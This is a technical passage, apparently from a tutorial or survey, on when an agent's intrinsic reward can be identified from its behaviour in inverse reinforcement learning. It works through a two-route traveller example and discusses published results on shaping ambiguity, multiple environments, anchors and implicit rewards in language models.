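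On three of the four simulated robots, the planner earned a total reward comparable to residual Q-learning trained for 4 million steps. It needed far less data, although the paper gives the amount used to learn the robot's dynamics as 200,000 steps in one place and 2,000 in another. The shaping in log π_b may help a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, the sum of λ log π_b along a path equals the base reward collected plus the soft value of the last state minus that of the first, so the score also accounts for future reward after the path ends.

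*Residual Policy Gradient* extends the technique to algorithms that adjust a policy directly. These algorithms must count the entropy bonus exactly once per step. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Wang and colleagues found that a correct version earned an average reward of about 4,990, while a version that counted the current step's bonus twice earned −115. The difference was much smaller for two other robots.

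*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses residual Q-learning when a person can only press an emergency stop. The added reward is −1 when the person presses it and 0 otherwise. This penalty alone does not define a task. In one simulation, the supervisor stopped a lander for descending too fast near the ground, and a method that only avoided interventions learned to stay away from the ground. Adding the penalty to the existing policy's implicit reward produced a policy that landed. Across supervisors who intervened for different reasons, this approach improved on the existing policy more consistently than only avoiding interventions did, particularly when the interventions carried little information.

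### Strict maximisers after a change in the base reward

The cancellation fails for a strict maximiser, because the rewards that fit its behaviour can differ by much more than shaping. If every trip goes through Y and the base gap is −1, the intrinsic gap could be any number above 1, such as 1.5 or 5. After the toll lowers the base gap to −3, an intrinsic gap of 1.5 gives a total of −1.5, so every trip goes through X, while an intrinsic gap of 5 gives a total of 2, so every trip still goes through Y.

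The observer cannot tell which is right from any amount of data collected under the old base reward, and can safely forecast behaviour only for some changes to that reward. If the observed policy is optimal for the old total reward and also for the change in the base reward, it is optimal for their sum. A subsidy for the Y road would therefore keep the traveller there under every compatible intrinsic reward.

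### Counting the base reward twice

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning returns the total reward, r_b + r_i, unless the observer includes the base reward r_b in the model. Treating this total as the intrinsic reward r_i and adding it to r_b counts the base reward twice, giving 2r_b + r_i.

For the traveller, this sum has a gap of −1 + 1.386 = 0.386 and predicts that 60% of trips go through Y, but in the data 80% do. The opposite mistake, using the intrinsic reward without the base reward, gives a gap of 2.386 and predicts 92%.

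A machine that strictly maximises the doubled reward would still choose Y here. But if the demonstrator had gone through Y on 60% of trips, the total gap would have been 0.405 and the doubled reward's gap −0.595. The machine would then always choose X, although the demonstrator preferred Y. This reversal happens whenever the demonstrator goes through Y on between 50% and 73% of trips.

Checking the forecast against the original data exposes this mistake as long as the base reward stays the same. If the base reward changes, there may be no data to check the forecast against. With the toll, the doubled reward is r_b′ + r_b + r_i, which predicts 17% for Y instead of 35%.

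The same error can arise in fine-tuning. A penalty for diverging from an existing policy already includes the base reward, up to shaping, so an engineer who also adds r_b counts the old task twice.

### Forecasts after the toll

An observer who assumes the wrong temperature can reproduce the old behaviour perfectly and still forecast the new behaviour badly. If the observer assumes a temperature of 1 but the traveller's is 0.5, the observer estimates an intrinsic gap of 2.386 when the true gap is 1.693. The observer then predicts that 35% of trips will go through Y after the toll. The traveller's total gap is 1.693 − 3 = −1.307, so at a temperature of 0.5 only 7% of trips do.

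Let w be the weight the traveller gives the base reward. Before the toll, the estimate absorbs any error in w or λ, so the forecast matches the data. When the base reward changes, the observer adds r_b′ − r_b to the fitted total, but the traveller responds as if the change were

(w/λ)(r_b′ − r_b).

The forecast is therefore right for every possible change only if w/λ is 1. With λ = 0.5 and w = 1, a toll of 2 affects the traveller as much as the observer would expect a toll of 4 to.

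Every traveller in the table goes through Y on 80% of trips before the toll. For each one, the observer assumes the traveller is soft-optimal with w = λ = 1, estimates an intrinsic gap of 2.386, and predicts that 35% of trips will go through Y after the toll.

| What is true of the traveller | Actual share through Y after the toll |
|---|---|
| The observer's model is right | 35% |
| Ignores the base reward | 80% |
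| Gives the base reward double weight | 7% |
| Has a temperature of 0.5 | 7% |
| Ignores the second step of each route | 80% |
| Believes the X route costs 3.386 instead of 1 | 35% |
| Takes Y out of habit on 73% of trips, and otherwise follows the base reward | 74% |

The traveller with the mistaken belief behaves as predicted only while the belief lasts. If this traveller learned that the roadworks on the X route had finished, the share of trips through Y would fall to 5%, because the traveller has no intrinsic preference for Y.

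Small changes cause much smaller errors. After a toll of 0.1, the observer would predict that 78.4% of trips go through Y, and the traveller with a temperature of 0.5 would go through Y on 76.6%.

### A road back to A

The cancellation fails if the roads change, even when the observer has the right temperature and weight. Suppose there is no toll or discounting, and a new link lets the traveller return from Y to A with a base reward of −1. Going from A to Y also has a base reward of −1, so the round trip has a base reward of −2.

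If the intrinsic reward is 2.386 for entering Y, each loop earns 0.386. A strict maximiser would loop forever and never reach G. For a soft-optimal traveller, each additional loop multiplies a trajectory's weight by e^0.386, or about 1.47, so the partition function is infinite and no soft-optimal policy exists. Limiting the number of steps would make the partition function finite, but the best plan would still be to loop until just before the limit. Looping would also remain the best plan with a discount factor very close to 1.

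If the intrinsic reward is instead 2.386 for leaving Y towards G, each loop earns −2 and multiplies a path's weight by 0.135, so the partition function is finite, at about 2.13. The traveller turns back at least once on 13.5% of trips and finishes through Y on 80%, as before.

These two rewards were indistinguishable on the old roads. They would still agree if the observer shaped the return link too, as with the earlier link from X to Y, but an observer who has never seen the return link has no reason to shape it.

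Most people would tire of the endless loop after a lap or two, even if they loved the view on the road into Y. The reward would then depend on how many times the traveller had already passed, which the states A, X, Y and G don't record. A reward that works for single trips can omit this dependence without affecting the fit.

### Bonuses that depend only on the state

A bonus that depends only on the current state adds the same amount to every action available there, but it can still change the optimal policy because actions affect which states the agent visits next. An observer therefore can't safely ignore errors of this form.

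The two routes are a counterexample. Under the base reward alone, a strict maximiser goes through X. A bonus of 1.5 for being in Y raises that route's reward to −0.5, above the −1 for X, so the optimal policy switches to Y. The proportion of trips that a soft-optimal traveller makes through Y rises from 27% to 62%.

The bonus doesn't affect the choice at Y, which has only one road out. It affects the choice at A, because it makes reaching Y more valuable. On these routes, a state-only bonus is a shaping term only if X and Y receive the same bonus. More generally, a bonus b(s) is harmless shaping if some function v satisfies b(s) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for every action in every state.

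The claim, though mistaken in general, is true for decisions that don't affect which states come later. For example, when a language model gives one complete response to a prompt, a bonus that depends only on the prompt raises the reward of every response to that prompt by the same amount.

### Places the agent had no reason to visit

A new base reward can make an agent go somewhere it used to avoid, and the observer knows almost nothing about the intrinsic reward there. Suppose there had always been a third road, over a mountain through W, with a base reward of −8. A soft-optimal traveller with no intrinsic reward for taking it would do so on about one trip in 5,500, so the observer would almost certainly not see it in 100 trips.

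Then a tunnel raises the base reward of the W route to −1. The forecast depends on an intrinsic reward that the data barely constrain:

| Intrinsic reward for the W route | Share of trips through W before the tunnel | Share after the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | about 0% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.02% | 17% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 97% |

Even with an intrinsic reward of 5, the W route would be missing from 7% of samples of 100 trips, so the observer can't confidently rule out that value. An estimate based on log ratios of observed frequencies would set the reward to minus infinity and predict that nobody uses the tunnel. A method that keeps weights near zero unless the data change them would predict that 17% use it, but neither prediction comes from evidence about W.

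Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in a simulated room in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They wanted a robot to respect preferences that its owner, Alice, had forgotten to mention. The robot sees only the state of the room when Alice switches it on, not her earlier actions. If a fragile vase is still intact after she has been walking around, she probably cared about not breaking it.

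Their algorithm considers every way Alice could have acted before that moment. It assumes she was soft-optimal and searches for the reward weights that make the observed state most likely. The gradient is an average of the usual maximum-causal-entropy gradients, weighted by how probable each possible past is. The algorithm needs known transition probabilities and a list of features written by hand. The robot then maximises

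inferred reward + c × specified reward,

where the specified reward is what Alice asked for and c is a weight that the researchers tuned.

They compared this with three alternatives: following the specified reward alone, penalising any change in the room's features, and "relative reachability", which penalises actions that make other states harder to reach.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalise changes | Relative reachability | Inferred plus specified |
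|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | failed | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | failed | failed | succeeded | succeeded |
| Pick apples without being asked | failed | failed | failed | succeeded |
| Use a battery to keep the train running, as asked | succeeded | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeded |
| The same, without being asked | failed | failed | failed | succeeded |
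| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | failed | succeeded | succeeded | failed |

In the last test, the vase was far from any sensible route to Alice's goal, so finding it intact gave no evidence about her preferences. The inferred weight on broken vases was close to zero. The robot's task took it past the vase, and the robot walked straight through it. The cruder methods avoided the vase because they penalize almost any change.

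This failure disappeared when the robot didn't know where Alice had started. It then had to consider starting points from which her shortest path would have crossed the vase, so the intact vase became evidence again. But if the robot had good reason to rule out those starting points, it would again have no evidence about the vase.

### Combining a request with an inferred reward

Shah and colleagues also found a conflict between the inferred and specified rewards that is unrelated to unvisited states. The inferred reward covers everything Alice was trying to do, including her own errand, because the algorithm does not fit an intrinsic reward on top of a known one. It also tends to be high for the present state of the room, because the algorithm assumes that Alice's efforts produced that state. A robot maximising only the inferred reward would often do nothing, but the specified reward usually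 requires a change.

The weight c sets the balance between the base reward and the inferred reward. If c is low, the robot preserves the room but neglects the errand. If c is high, it does the errand but ignores the vase. The researchers tuned this balance for every method in the comparison, but outside a simulation an engineer would have no true reward to tune against.

An alternative is for the robot to take the specified reward as its initial guess about Alice's reward, then update that guess from the state of the room. This assumes that Alice's own reward is probably close to what she asks the robot to do, but she may well be asking because she wants something different from what she has been doing. The method sounds more principled than addition, but the two performed about equally well, and addition seemed slightly more robust to the choice of trade-off.

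A better solution might be to split Alice's reward into her errand and her standing preferences, such as keeping vases intact, and add only the standing preferences to the request, so that the robot doesn't also take on her errand. Shah and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that observing several people with different errands could make this split possible, because all of them would share the standing preferences.

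### Helpers that do not help

When several agents interact, an inferred reward for one agent can become part of another's objective. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents who care about each other. With two agents, each one's total reward is

own intrinsic reward + altruism level × partner's intrinsic reward.

An agent with an altruism level of 0 is purely self-interested, one with a level of 1 values its own reward and its partner's equally, and one with a negative level wants the partner to do badly. "Intrinsic" here means what an agent wants for itself. The partner's reward plays the role that the base reward did for the traveller, except that the observer knows neither the partner's reward nor its weight.

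Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each agent is soft-optimal given how the others behave. They prove that even if the observer knows the altruism levels, behaviour in a single group determines each intrinsic reward only up to potential shaping. But if every agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, the observer can determine the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. The theorem requires a known temperature and accurate policies, and the condition on the groups is hard to check in practice.

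One experiment tested the consequences in a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work each shift. One chef earns reward for delivering food, another for cooking, and the third for both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After the chefs' rewards were inferred from 1,000 trajectories, an AI partner replaced one chef. It maximised the replaced chef's inferred reward plus the remaining chef's inferred reward multiplied by a chosen altruism level, which was varied from −8 to 8.

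| Method | Data | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the remaining chef's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian method | three pairs of chefs | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Bayesian method | one pair | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Multi-agent marginal Q-learning | one pair | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the demonstrations | one pair | none inferred | 0.548 |

The errors are scaled so that random guessing would score 1. The last column's error compares how well the remaining chef does with the AI partner and with an ideal partner given the true rewards.

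With rewards from marginal Q-learning, the remaining chef's reward stayed flat, and in some cases fell, as the AI partner's altruism level rose. Villin and Dimitrakakis conclude that an agent tuned to be kind can behave adversarially if the observer fails to separate altruism from intrinsic reward.

A change in dynamics could produce this result, because each chef is part of the other's environment. The shaping term in the estimate depends on how the old partner behaved, and it cancels only while the partner behaves that way. The AI partner behaves differently, so the term no longer cancels, and a high altruism level multiplies it along with the chef's real preferences.

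The comparison between one pair and three pairs supports this explanation, because both used the same Bayesian method and the same total number of trajectories. The comparison with marginal Q-learning is less clear, because marginal Q-learning also estimates rewards differently. Ambiguity may also matter less in practice than the theorem suggests. In a separate test on random three-player games, another of the paper's Bayesian methods estimated altruism levels with an error of only 0.059 from a single group, compared with 0.040 from several. That method was much less reliable in four-player games.

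### Implicit rewards in language models

A language model's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), the scaled log ratio of its policy to a reference policy. We can compute it for a new response and combine it with other rewards. These implicit rewards often rank responses less accurately than explicit reward models, which apply a linear layer to the language model's internal representation. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates this difference, which is puzzling because both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss.

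Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to produce them. Some researchers had suggested that it needed to learn both, because raising the reward of a correct response means raising its probability. But to rate correct responses above incorrect ones by a margin δ, the model never has to raise the combined probability of the correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 1 and a margin of 1.386, that factor is 4, so a model that started out answering correctly once in a million attempts could rank every pair correctly while still answering correctly only four times in a million.

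An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. These are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, and they are hard to find but easy to check. After training, the implicit reward model did not generate any valid routes, but it distinguished valid from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%.

Their explanation is that implicit rewards rely more on the particular words in a response. During training, an explicit model changes its scores mainly through the internal representation, which can be similar for two responses with the same meaning. An implicit model adjusts the probabilities of specific tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes. Raising the reward of one response may therefore leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

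In experiments with six language models, explicit rewards were usually more accurate than implicit rewards on paraphrased or translated test responses. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or programming, so a general weakness on unfamiliar material does not explain their lower accuracy on paraphrases and translations.

Potential shaping can't explain the gap either. Razin and colleagues measured the ranking of complete responses to the same prompt, and shaping never changes that ranking. The implicit form doesn't even allow shaping, because the model's probabilities must add up to one.

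The reward is also not unique in a looser sense, because a finite set of comparisons does not determine the rewards of unseen responses, just as 100 trips did not determine the reward for the W route. The design of the reward model determines what rewards training assigns to those responses. An implicit reward that fits its training comparisons perfectly can therefore still mislead when added to another reward, particularly if the combined reward favours responses with wording that the comparisons did not include.

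## Evidence that narrows the set of possible rewards

Any two rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent's policy differ by a shaping term, F_v(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. More observations of the agent in the same environment cannot narrow the set of possible rewards. But F_v depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so observing the agent under different transition probabilities or a different discount factor can narrow it. Prior knowledge about the reward may also exclude most of the candidates. If the base reward changes, an observer can use the agent's response to find the ratio of its temperature to the weight it gives that reward.

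### The same reward in two environments

For example, while the drawbridge on the Y road was up on half of all trips, the traveller went through Y on 27% of trips, and the observer couldn't tell whether the traveller disliked the road or the waiting. Let y be the weight on going through Y, relative to X, and k the weight on waiting. At temperature 1, a share of 27% means y + k/2 = −1. After repairs, the bridge is up on a quarter of trips. If the share rises to 50%, then y + k/4 = 0, so k = −4 and y = 1. If it stays at 27%, then k = 0 and y = −1.

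Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this in their second theorem. Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward and a known temperature, but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each agent's policy is compatible with one family of rewards, and the true reward belongs to both families. Two candidates can both fit only if their difference is a shaping term in each environment:

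w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action,

where the tilde marks the second environment. Constant functions always satisfy this equation. If every solution has at least one of w and w̃ constant, the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing", and the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant.

Observing travellers with different discount factors can show whether a bonus is for the view on the road into Y or the café on the road out. Suppose one traveller doesn't discount and goes through Y on 80% of trips, and another has the same total reward but gives the second step half weight. If the bonus of 1.386 is for the view, the second traveller also goes through Y on 80% of trips. If it is for the café, it counts for only 0.693 at the turning, and the second traveller goes through Y on 67% of trips. With about 90 trips by each traveller, this difference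 would be twice its standard error. If the second traveller's discount factor were 0.95, the predicted share for the café would be 78.9%, and each traveller would need to make about 10,000 trips.

Some ambiguity remains even then, because adding any amount to both roads out of A, or to both roads into G, changes no choice at any discount factor. The two routes are therefore not value-distinguishing, although the two travellers reveal where the bonus is.

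Cao and colleagues' numerical search for a reward had failed from all six starting points when it used only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95. When they repeated the search with the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 added, it recovered the true reward up to a constant each time. The remaining numerical error was about a tenth as large as before.

### A condition that a computer can check

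The definition of value-distinguishing is hard to verify directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. Put these two blocks side by side, and stack the resulting rows for all actions:

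( I − γ₁T₁ₐ   I − γ₂T₂ₐ ).

With n states, the matrix has 2n columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. The required rank is one less than the number of columns because behaviour cannot determine the constant. The same construction works for more agents, and with three the required rank is 3n − 1.

In 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires. The condition also held in a simulated 100-square grid, where moves sometimes went wrong, when the two agents had different error rates or discount factors. In each case, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant.

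An observer who has only estimated the transition probabilities needs a margin of safety, because a tiny error can raise the rank of a matrix. A matrix with a singular value near zero is close to one of lower rank. Suppose the error in each estimated transition matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most ε. Rolland and colleagues show that the true matrix meets the condition if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated one exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε.

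Their condition can never hold if the state includes something that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather. A traveller may love sunshine, but if both roads are equally sunny, this never influences a choice. The reward for sunshine would remain undetermined no matter how many agents were observed, or in how many climates. A preference for the Y road on sunny days does affect choices, so it can still be detected.

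These theorems assume that r(s, a) stays the same when the transitions change. The drawbridge example meets this assumption if "waiting at the bridge" is a state with its own reward. If the observer instead records one average reward for turning towards Y, that average changes with the repairs, and the theorems do not apply.

The rank condition is the same for an intrinsic reward, even if the known base reward differs between environments, because subtracting each base reward changes only the known side of the equations. This is our own extension of the published result.

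Demonstrators who differ only in how randomly they choose add much less information. If a second traveller on the same roads has the same reward but goes through Y on 94% of trips, the log-odds are twice as large, so this traveller's temperature is half the first one's. But the shaping terms are the same because the transitions and the discount factor are the same, so we still can't separate the view from the café. This is also why Villin and Dimitrakakis's result depended on a change in the agents' surroundings, with every agent required to appear in two sufficiently different groups.

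### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in a third environment may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the first two agents gives the right policy in the third environment if and only if watching an agent there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further. Equivalently, adding the third environment to the matrix must raise its rank by exactly n.

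For example, if the two travellers with different discount factors go through Y on 80% and 67% of trips, the bonus is on the road out of Y, and a traveller with a discount factor of 0.75 should go through Y on 74% of trips. The undetermined amounts are the same for both routes, so they cancel. More generally, observing behaviour at two discount factors is enough to predict it at any other in the same environment if one action "commutes" with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

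Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a grid where wind pushed the agent one extra square. The wind direction was part of the state, so no amount of data could identify the reward. Once they had data from four agents, each with a different wind distribution, data from more agents added no information. The inferred reward still gave the optimal policy under new wind distributions. They conjecture that the number four is related to the number of wind directions.

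Another example is an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The model had 400 states, so identification required a rank of 799. Two firms whose productivity was unpredictable to different degrees gave a rank of 552, which was too low for identification. The condition for prediction still held for a third firm with far more volatile productivity.

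Restricting the firm's reward to a weighted sum of three known features, including sales and investment, made the reward fully identifiable. It removed even the ambiguity of an added constant, because no combination of those features is constant. The restriction therefore compensated for the firm's lack of control over productivity, but only because the researchers knew that the reward had this form.

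### Choosing which environments to use

An experimenter who controls the environment can choose changes that reveal more. Amin and Singh study this for a strict maximiser whose reward depends only on the state, and first suppose that the experimenter can set every transition probability. Their procedure has two stages:

1. **Find the best and worst states.** Pair up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and another moves it to the partner state. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. All pairs fit into one experiment, and each experiment halves the number of candidates.
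2. **Compare the other states with gambles.** In every other state, one action keeps the agent there for good. The other sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α. Its choice shows whether the state is better or worse than the gamble. Adjust α separately for each state, halving the range of possible values each time.

The number of experiments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the maximum error on a scale from the worst state to the best. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

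The procedure finds the reward up to a positive scale and an added constant, provided the true reward is not constant. If R is the estimate, the total reward is aR + c for some unknown positive a, and the intrinsic reward is aR + c − r_b, where r_b is the base reward. Different values of a give intrinsic rewards that rank the states differently, so the observer needs other evidence to fix the scale.

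Few experimenters can change an environment this freely. For a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment that would rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards if the agent responded in the least informative way. They prove that this rule eliminates almost as much volume as the best strategy, using at most a logarithmic factor more experiments.

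They tested the greedy rule on simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which the experimenter could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square was more than 5 even in the best of many attempts. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

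These results rely on an agent that never makes a mistake. Each observed action rules out every reward under which another action would have been better, so one mistake could rule out the true reward.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to narrow the set is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, as it might if the agent cares where it is but not how it got there. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Fu, Luo and Levine, uses this restriction in an adversarial method. Its classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator, not the learner, as

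exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where π is the learner's policy. The learner in turn trains to make its steps indistinguishable from the demonstrator's. If it succeeds, the probability is one half for every step, so f equals log π.

For a soft-optimal demonstrator with temperature 1, a state-only reward and deterministic transitions, log π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). One solution is then g = r and h = V, where g is the reward and h is the shaping. Whether this solution is unique up to constants depends on the environment.

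Cao and colleagues show that, with deterministic transitions, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, using the same or different actions. Links also chain, so if X is linked to Y and Y to G, then X is linked to G.

Suppose the traveller returns to A after every trip to G, the discount factor γ is below 1, and the temperature is 1. The condition fails on the original roads. The traveller can go from A to either X or Y, so those two are linked. But X, Y and G each have only one possible next state, so neither G nor A is linked to any other state. We can add any amount c to the rewards of X and Y and subtract c/γ from the reward of G without affecting behaviour.

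Now let the traveller wait for one step in any place. From A the traveller can reach A, X or Y, and from X either X or G, so all four states are linked and the condition holds. The choice between two actions at a state reveals the difference in soft value between the states they lead to:

log(π(a | s)/π(a′ | s)) = γ(V(s′ₐ) − V(s′ₐ′)),

where s′ₐ is the state that action a leads to. These differences connect all four states, so they determine V up to a constant, and r(s) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′) then gives the reward.

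The data give five independent ratios of this kind, but the four soft values have only three independent differences, so the data also provide two checks. If the ratios are inconsistent, no state-only reward fits. For example, if the traveller enjoys the road into Y, the reward is for an action at A. The choices to wait at X and Y would still reveal how the soft values of X and Y differ, but the choice of road at A would favour Y by more than this difference predicts.

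The original roads don't allow such a check. A reward that depends only on the state can explain the traveller's preference only if it is higher in Y than in X, which corresponds to the café. If the true attraction is the view, the method fits the old data perfectly but predicts that 44% of trips will use a new link from X to Y, when only 17% would.

When transitions are random, linked states are not enough. If the agent has only one action, its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward, even if every state can follow every other. Cao and colleagues note that Fu, Luo and Levine did not state precisely what their version requires of the actions, and that some readings of it are too weak. It is enough that all states are linked and that each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states.

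The observer can apply the restriction to the intrinsic reward alone by subtracting the known base reward from λ log π before solving for V, which leaves the condition unchanged. Rolland and colleagues also point out that this is the same condition under which two discount factors in one environment identify any reward, even one that depends on more than the state.

### Behaviour close to a deadline

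A known deadline can make a reward identifiable from a single agent's behaviour, even if the reward depends on more than the state, because the agent looks ahead less as the deadline approaches. If the traveller is at A with one step left, the view still makes Y four times as likely as X, but the café has no effect because there is no time to reach it.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study soft-optimal agents with deterministic transitions, a fixed starting state and a reward that depends only on the state and action. They draw a graph with a point for every state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every point can be reached from every other and the deadline is long enough, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic. A graph is aperiodic when no whole number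 above 1 divides the length of every cycle.

On the roads with a return from G to A, every cycle's length is divisible by three, so the condition fails. All trajectories of a given length leave A the same number of times and enter G the same number of times, so we can still move reward between these stages. If the traveller can also wait at A, there is a cycle of length one, so the condition holds. Every state-action pair can then occur exactly three steps after a wait at A, so a deadline of six steps is enough.

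Kim and colleagues give a test that runs in time proportional to the number of arrows in the graph. They suggest that a neuroscientist studying a mouse's preferences should design the maze so that the mouse can stay still, which creates a cycle of length one. This is easy to do, but the mouse would also have to know the deadline and plan for it, which seems hard to arrange.

### Few changes and few features

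If the reward can change over time, one number is undetermined for each state at each time step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) looks for simple explanations of the policy. One of its methods finds a reward that fits the policy and changes as few times as possible.

The algorithm works backwards from the final step. It finds the longest stretch of time that an unchanging reward can explain, records a change at the start of that stretch, and repeats the process on the earlier steps. It checks whether an unchanging reward fits by solving linear equations. Shehab and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure always achieves the minimum number of changes and runs in polynomial time.

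Their other method allows the reward to change at every step but assumes it is always a weighted sum of the same few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. If the rewards at different times are the columns of a matrix, the smallest possible number of features is the rank of that matrix. Minimising a rank is hard in general, so they solve an easier convex problem instead.

A real agent's reward may change more often or involve more features than necessary and fit the data just as well. The minimum is still a lower bound. If no reward with fewer than three changes fits a soft-optimal agent's policy, the agent's reward changed at least three times. But preferring fewer changes or fewer features doesn't help distinguish the view from the café, because each is a single feature that stays constant.

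### Anchors

An anchor is a reward that the observer knows in advance for some action in each state. In Magnac and Thesmar's model, the reference option plays this role. Cao and colleagues' first theorem shows why anchors work. If a₀ is the anchor action, rearranging the formula for compatible rewards gives

v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a₀] = r(s, a₀) − λ log π(a₀ | s).

Everything on the right is known. With γ below 1, this system of linear equations has exactly one solution v, which determines the reward of every other action. Knowing the average reward under some policy in each state is also enough, because averaging the equation over that policy's actions gives another system with one solution. Anchors therefore remove all the shaping ambiguity, including the constant, if the temperature and discount factor are correct.

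The natural anchor for an intrinsic reward is an action a₀ known to have no intrinsic reward, so that r(s, a₀) equals the base reward. Suppose the traveller has no intrinsic reward on either step of the route through X or on the road from Y to G. At temperature 1, the soft values are then −0.5 at X, −1 at Y and 0.61 at A, and the road from A to Y must have an intrinsic reward of 2.386.

But assuming that the road out of Y has no intrinsic reward already rules out the café. If the observer had chosen the road into Y as the anchor, they would have assigned the whole 2.386 to the road out. Economists often set the reference option's worth to zero for convenience, but that doesn't show that it is zero.

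A better anchor is a situation where the observer has reason to expect no intrinsic reward. For example, if the café closes for a month, it contributes nothing during that time. If the traveller still goes through Y on 80% of trips, the café was not the attraction. If the café accounted for all of the 2.386, the share would fall to the 27% predicted from the base reward alone.

A mistaken anchor adds a shaping term to the estimate, so forecasts remain correct after a toll but can fail when the roads change.

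### Changing the known base reward

If the council introduces a toll, the observer sees how the traveller responds to a known change in the base reward. We used Cao and colleagues' first theorem to work out what this response reveals, and our result is unpublished.

Let b be the base gap between Y and X, i the intrinsic gap, and w the weight the traveller gives the base reward. The log-odds of choosing Y are

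ℓ = (w b + i)/λ.

With two different base gaps, b₁ and b₂, subtracting one equation from the other removes i:

λ/w = (b₁ − b₂)/(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

Suppose 80% of trips go through Y when the base gap is −1, and 6.8% do after a toll of 2 lowers the gap to −3. The log-odds fall by 4, from 1.386 to −2.614, so λ/w = 2/4 = 0.5. If w = 1, the temperature is 0.5 and the intrinsic gap is 0.5 × 1.386 + 1 = 1.693. With 100 trips before the toll and 100 after, the standard errors are about 0.06 for λ/w and 0.11 for the intrinsic gap.

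The observer can't identify w and λ separately. A traveller with w = 2, λ = 1 and an intrinsic gap of 3.386 would respond in the same way to every toll. In both cases, though, the traveller would give up 1.693 units of base reward to go through Y. Choosing w = 1 expresses the intrinsic reward in the units of the base reward.

The same reasoning works for any number of states. Let π and π′ be the policies before and after the base reward changes from r_b to r_b′ on the same roads. Subtracting one form of the theorem from the other gives

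w(r_b′ − r_b) = λ log(π′/π) + a shaping term.

This determines λ/w unless the change in the base reward is itself a shaping term. For example, a refundable deposit on entering Y is a shaping term for a traveller who doesn't discount. It doesn't change the traveller's behaviour, so it gives no information about λ/w.

The intrinsic reward cancels out of this equation, so adding a shaping term to it changes nothing. At λ = 0.5 and w = 1, an intrinsic reward of 1.693 for entering Y and one of 1.693 for leaving Y both predict 80% before the toll and 6.8% after it. Their predictions also match at every other toll, wherever on the Y route the council collects it. To tell the two rewards apart, the observer still needs a change in the roads or the discount factor, a justified restriction on the reward, or an anchor.

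Two base rewards are just enough to estimate λ/w and the intrinsic gap, so the model can fit any two shares strictly between 0% and 100% perfectly. A third base reward is needed to test the model. The traveller who takes Y out of habit on 73% of trips, and otherwise follows the base reward, goes through Y on 80% of trips before the toll and 74% after it. An observer who fitted the soft-optimal model to these two shares would predict 67% after a toll of 4, but the habitual traveller would still go through Y on 73% of trips.

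The calculation also assumes that the toll changes only the base reward. If the toll clears the traffic and makes the Y road more pleasant, it also raises the intrinsic reward. The traveller then seems less sensitive to the base reward than they are, and the observer overestimates λ/w.
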